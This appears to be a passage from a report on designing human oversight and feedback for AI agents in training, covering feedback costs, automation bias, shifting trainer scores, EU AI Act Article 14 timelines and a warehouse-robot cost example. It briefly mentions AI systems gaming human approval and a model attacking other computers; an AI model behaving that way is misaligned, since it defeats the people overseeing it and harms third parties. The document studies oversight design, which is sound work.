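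A designer who suspects gaming should reserve some human judgments for evaluation and never train on them. An evaluator needs about 350 of these judgments before the change and another 350 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in approval from 70% to 60%.

### Whether the agent can find success

Demonstrations matter most when an untrained agent almost never succeeds, as with the robot arms and the agents in 3D worlds. DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn without worked solutions partly because it could already solve some problems. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but it played against itself, so one side still won every game.

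The initial success rate is therefore worth measuring. A robot that makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts takes 17 hours on average to reach its first success. If a few demonstrations raise the rate to 5%, the average wait drops to 20 minutes, and more demonstrations can't shorten it by much. They may still help in other ways, but on the dashboard task even 200 demonstrations could not replace live corrections.

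Retzlaff and colleagues suggest that for such tasks the agent should first imitate people to learn basic behaviour, then use their preferences to refine it, and finally ask them about its remaining weak spots. Arabneydi and colleagues also suggest that simple tasks often suit teaching basics, while complex ones suit teaching finer points. Neither paper tests one order against another.

### When mistakes are dangerous

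Having a person check an action before it happens is worthwhile if

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the action is harmful, $d$ the probability that the person notices and stops a harmful one, $L$ the loss it would cause, and $c$ the cost of the check. (A fuller version would add to $c$ the value of good actions that the person wrongly blocks.) Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, the person stops 80% of those, and a check takes 30 seconds of a €30 hour, or €0.25. If the harm would cost €50,000, each check saves €4 on average. If it would cost €500, each check saves only €0.04 and isn't worth making.

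The Atari overseers checked every action, while the robot-arm operators could let most actions pass because a controller kept contact gentle. Much of this difference comes from how much harm a mistake could do. Limiting that harm can be better than having someone watch for mistakes.

Training also needs less supervision when someone can undo the agent's mistakes. The agent built by Xie and colleagues could wait until it was stuck before calling a person, because the person could put the mug back. Language-model training is harder to classify because only some of its mistakes can be undone. Anthropic could discard three days of training and return to an earlier copy of its model, but no company can reverse an attack its model has made on somebody else's computers.

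In fast tasks, $d$ can be close to zero even when the person is careful. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so each response arrived 6 to 24 decisions late. A warehouse vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 0.3 to 1.2 metres in that time, before it began to brake.

But having time to react isn't enough reason to require approval. Each cooling decision lasted five minutes, which gave operators time to object, and Google still removed the approval step because of the work involved. When dangers develop too quickly for people to react, they can set limits in advance, as the cooling operators did. Slowing the agent down can also help. Retzlaff and colleagues describe an agent that moves more slowly when uncertain, which gives the trainer time to respond and shows where feedback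 would be most useful.

Rare events can account for most of the expected loss, but their rarity makes each check less valuable and examples more work to collect, as in the labour formula from the Atari study. Random sampling is likely to miss them. If a million steps include 100 harmful ones, a reviewer who inspects 10,000 steps at random will see one on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

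Christiano and colleagues needed only a small sample because they were concerned with the agents' typical behaviour. When rare events matter more, watching the agent is most productive early in training, while it still makes many mistakes. Later, people will learn more from steps that software has flagged or from dangerous situations that they stage.

### What the person adds

A person may be worse than the agent at the task they are asked to help with. In *Q-OIL*, people's corrections were often no better than the robot's actions. Suppose a correction gains one unit of reward when it is better than the agent's action and loses one when it is worse. If 60% of corrections are better, the average gain is 0.2. If the agent improves until only 40% are better, the average loss is 0.2.

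Someone who is bad at one task may still be good at another. People who couldn't demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged robot could recognise one, and an operator who steers badly may still notice danger in advance. The designer should therefore compare the person with the agent separately for steering, judging and stopping.

Weak advice can also help if the agent doesn't simply obey it. Retzlaff and colleagues cite work in which agents that ignored human advice were more likely to settle on poor policies, even though human decisions could be less accurate. They also describe agents that compare a person's suggestion with the alternatives before acting. This is another reason to doubt the drone paper's general warning about too much advice.

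An agent that has to work with people needs information about them, however skilled it is at the task. Seven-player Diplomacy is the clearest case, while Go and two-player Diplomacy show that this factor doesn't apply to every game with an opponent. Providing the information can take fairly little human work. Diplodocus, for example, learned how people play from recorded games. But the recordings must come from suitable people, since a robot that has learned in one warehouse that workers pass on the left may get in the way in another where they pass on the right.

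Once an input is known to help, its price determines how much of it to buy. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, and the AI labels did as well on summaries, which is a good reason to use human labelers for other tasks. GPT-4o's user ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing, but a low price is no reason to use an input that causes harm.

Arabneydi and colleagues point out that computation also costs money, so saving labour can increase other costs. The extra practice may be cheap in a simulator, but on a real robot it wears out equipment, and someone may have to stand by to reset the scene.

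### How people behave as part of the system

People change how they give feedback as the agent changes, so they are not the steady source of information assumed above. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to walk quickly to a yellow square without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

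The researchers had programmed the dog in advance. In the first two rounds, it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, it took the safe detour for every group. The table shows how participants scored its first step in that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean score | Median score |
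|---|---|---|
| Bad: through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable: safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good: best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour if the dog had been bad and punish it otherwise, although it was the same step each time. Scores varied widely within each group. The bad group differed statistically significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

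MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people grade an action by its *advantage*, which is the value of the action minus the value of the agent's current behaviour:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of +5 for an agent that always picks the worst action and −5 for one that always picks the best. Once an agent has fully adopted an action, its advantage is zero, so a trainer who grades by advantage will eventually stop praising correct behaviour.

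A learning algorithm designed for feedback that stays the same for a given action can learn poorly when the trainer's scores change over time. MacGlashan and colleagues report that an agent trained with TAMER, an older method, can unlearn a behaviour when the trainer stops rewarding it. They designed COACH to treat feedback as an estimate of advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the agent's current behaviour, and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

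The dog experiment covers one step in a very simple task, and the dog never learned, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost in practice. It does suggest that designers should be careful about pooling early and late scores. Comparisons may be less affected because the person sees both behaviours at once, but the experiment didn't test this.

The dog experiment also gives a second explanation for why trainers give less feedback over time. They may be tired, or they may think the agent no longer needs it. Reminding them to give more would make sense in the first case but might do harm in the second. To tell which it is, the designer can give the trainer a new, badly behaved agent and see whether the feedback returns.

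There is much less evidence about attention over long periods. Hoque and colleagues argue that people tire and can't focus on many robots at once, but none of the cases includes a measurement of how an overseer's rate of catching mistakes changes during a shift. This gap is serious because the Atari overseers watched for about four and a half hours in total, and training the robot to fit a timing belt took six. Operators near the end of a successful training run have to watch for a mistake that may never come. Until someone measures how the catch rate changes, a designer should plan for breaks and not assume that $d$ is as high in the sixth hour as in the first.

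Over-reliance on automation, or *automation bias*, is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. It is easy to miss because, if a system's proposals are right 98% of the time, a person who approves everything is also right 98% of the time. A more useful measure is $d$, the share of bad proposals that the person rejects, which a designer can estimate by planting some errors. If a reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors, $d$ is about 0.5, give or take 0.15, and each check is worth half as much as a perfect reviewer's.

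People can also trust a system too little. Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks, so those tasks stayed in use. Another human check would help only if it caught more faults than it let back in. Tests with planted errors can also detect too little trust if they include sound items and correct warnings.

Even alert, well-meaning people will be somewhat inconsistent. Arabneydi and colleagues list mood, motivation and personal bias among the causes. Retzlaff and colleagues note that trainers tend to give more positive feedback than negative, and that users may need special training and an informative display before their interventions help. A few hours spent on instructions could therefore help more than a few hours of extra feedback.

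### Published guidance and the EU AI Act

Retzlaff and colleagues describe poor performance as the first sign that an agent needs human intervention. They add that a good agent can still fail when it moves from a simulator to the real world, so strong simulation results alone don't justify leaving it unsupervised in its first real trials. They recommend that after deployment the agent work mostly by itself and ask for help only when necessary, because relying too much on people makes it less practical.

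To support this, Retzlaff and colleagues propose a warning light that comes on when the agent's uncertainty passes a threshold, and a short check at start-up. Explanations should be available on demand, so that they don't overload the user, and must arrive promptly. In a car, an explanation that arrives several seconds late can't help the driver decide whether to take over. Retzlaff and colleagues also describe a "sweet spot" for interaction during training, but they don't give a number or a procedure for finding it.

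AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives similar advice in a non-binding guide to human oversight. It distinguishes between intervening in every decision, monitoring a system and intervening while it runs, and deciding when to use it at all. It considers intervening in every decision impossible or undesirable in many cases. Other things being equal, AESIA says, the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the verification and governance should be. Google did much the same when it replaced human approval with layers of limits.

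Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while these are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page calls for oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it.

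The people in charge must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or reverse it. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters for robots, since cutting the power to an arm holding a heavy box might make it drop the box on someone.

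Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing and border control. It doesn't specify how many hours of monitoring are enough or how many decisions a person should review. It also doesn't specify how much human feedback to use in training, because it covers systems in use.

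Checking compliance could be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. For example, finding out whether operators press a stop button in time requires a trial with real operators, because a checklist can only confirm that the system has the button.

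These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their original start date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products.

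Whether Article 14 of the AI Act applies to a particular robot depends on what its software does and which product rules cover it. Under the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience isn't a "safety component" unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For one group of regulated products, Article 14 doesn't apply directly. For another, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where equivalent product rules can limit some of the AI Act's requirements. The Omnibus also amended the EU's machinery regulation, so a robot maker has to read that law too.

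### Three designs for a warehouse robot

An invented example shows how these factors combine. A company is training a robot to move boxes from shelves to a conveyor belt and can spend up to 40 operator hours. A fence keeps people away, so accidents damage boxes but can't injure anyone.

Every design starts with 4 hours of demonstrations, followed by 36 hours of practice in which the robot makes 1,800 attempts. Without help, it would crush or drop 100 boxes, each costing €40. An operator costs €30 an hour. After training, the robot handles 10,000 boxes before the company retrains it, and each failure costs €0.50 in worker time to fix.

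In the first design, the robot practises alone. In the second, an operator watches throughout and prevents 90% of the accidents. In the third, the robot calls for help before 70 of the 100 accidents and raises 170 false alarms. The operator spends three minutes on each call, including the interruption to other work, and prevents 90% of those 70 accidents. The success rates after training are assumptions too.

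| | Practises alone | Operator watches | Calls for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator hours | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| Labour | €120 | €1,200 | €480 |
| Boxes damaged | 100 | 10 | 37 |
| Damage | €4,000 | €400 | €1,480 |
| Success after training | 80% | 96% | 93% |
| Cost of later failures | €1,000 | €200 | €350 |
| Total | €5,120 | €1,800 | €2,310 |

Watching is the cheapest design even though it uses the most labour. If the operator's attention wanders over the 36 hours and they prevent only 60% of accidents, while everything else stays the same, damage under watching rises to €1,600 and its total cost to €3,000. Calling for help then becomes the best choice. The switch happens when the operator prevents fewer than about 77% of accidents. The company can't choose well without estimating what share of accidents its operator would prevent, and the published cases don't provide an estimate.

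The cost of a damaged box also matters. With the operator back at 90%, calling for help would be cheaper than watching if each damaged box cost less than about €21.

If people could enter the area, the company would first need safeguards that work even when the operator isn't paying attention, such as sensors that stop the robot when someone comes close. Adding a price for injuries to the table would not replace these safeguards, but the company could then compare the costs of the designs that have them.

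### What to measure before reducing human input

A designer who wants to reduce human input should first record all the time people spend, including watching, waiting, resetting the scene and returning to interrupted work. The intervention rate leaves out most of this time. In the watched design, if the operator stepped in 90 times for ten seconds each, the intervention rate would be only 0.7%.

Next, the agent needs a test without human help, in the conditions where it will work. The test needs more trials when a failure could do more harm. It takes about 3,000 successes in a row to show that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If the agent can't safely make that many attempts, the results don't yet justify removing a person who guards against rare accidents.

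Before relying on an alarm, the designer can run it silently while a person still watches, then count the dangerous moments it missed. Estimating a 70% warning rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 dangerous moments. The warehouse robot would produce 100 in its whole training run, so the company might use most of its operator hours before it knew whether it needed them. Staging some dangerous moments would give an answer sooner. Staging them both early and late in a shift would also show how well the operator is paying attention.

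The quality of human input needs testing as well as its quantity. Metz and colleagues list seven qualities of feedback: expressiveness, cognitive ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. There are simple tests for some of these. Asking the same person the same question a week later shows how consistent their answers are, and asking several people shows where they disagree. Repeating questions about the agent's earlier behaviour can reveal whether people's standards have shifted as the agent has improved.

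The designer can check whether the latest batch of feedback was informative by training with and without it and comparing the results on judgments kept out of training. If the batch made no difference, collecting another like it is probably a waste of time, though a different kind of input might still help.

The last test is to reduce one kind of input and leave the others alone. For a finished agent with a fixed policy, the designer can alternate days with and without the human step, much as the researchers alternated controllers in the two commercial buildings. Alternating days doesn't work during training, because the agent carries what it learned on one day into the next. The designer instead needs several separate training runs for each amount of help, because even runs with the same amount can turn out differently.
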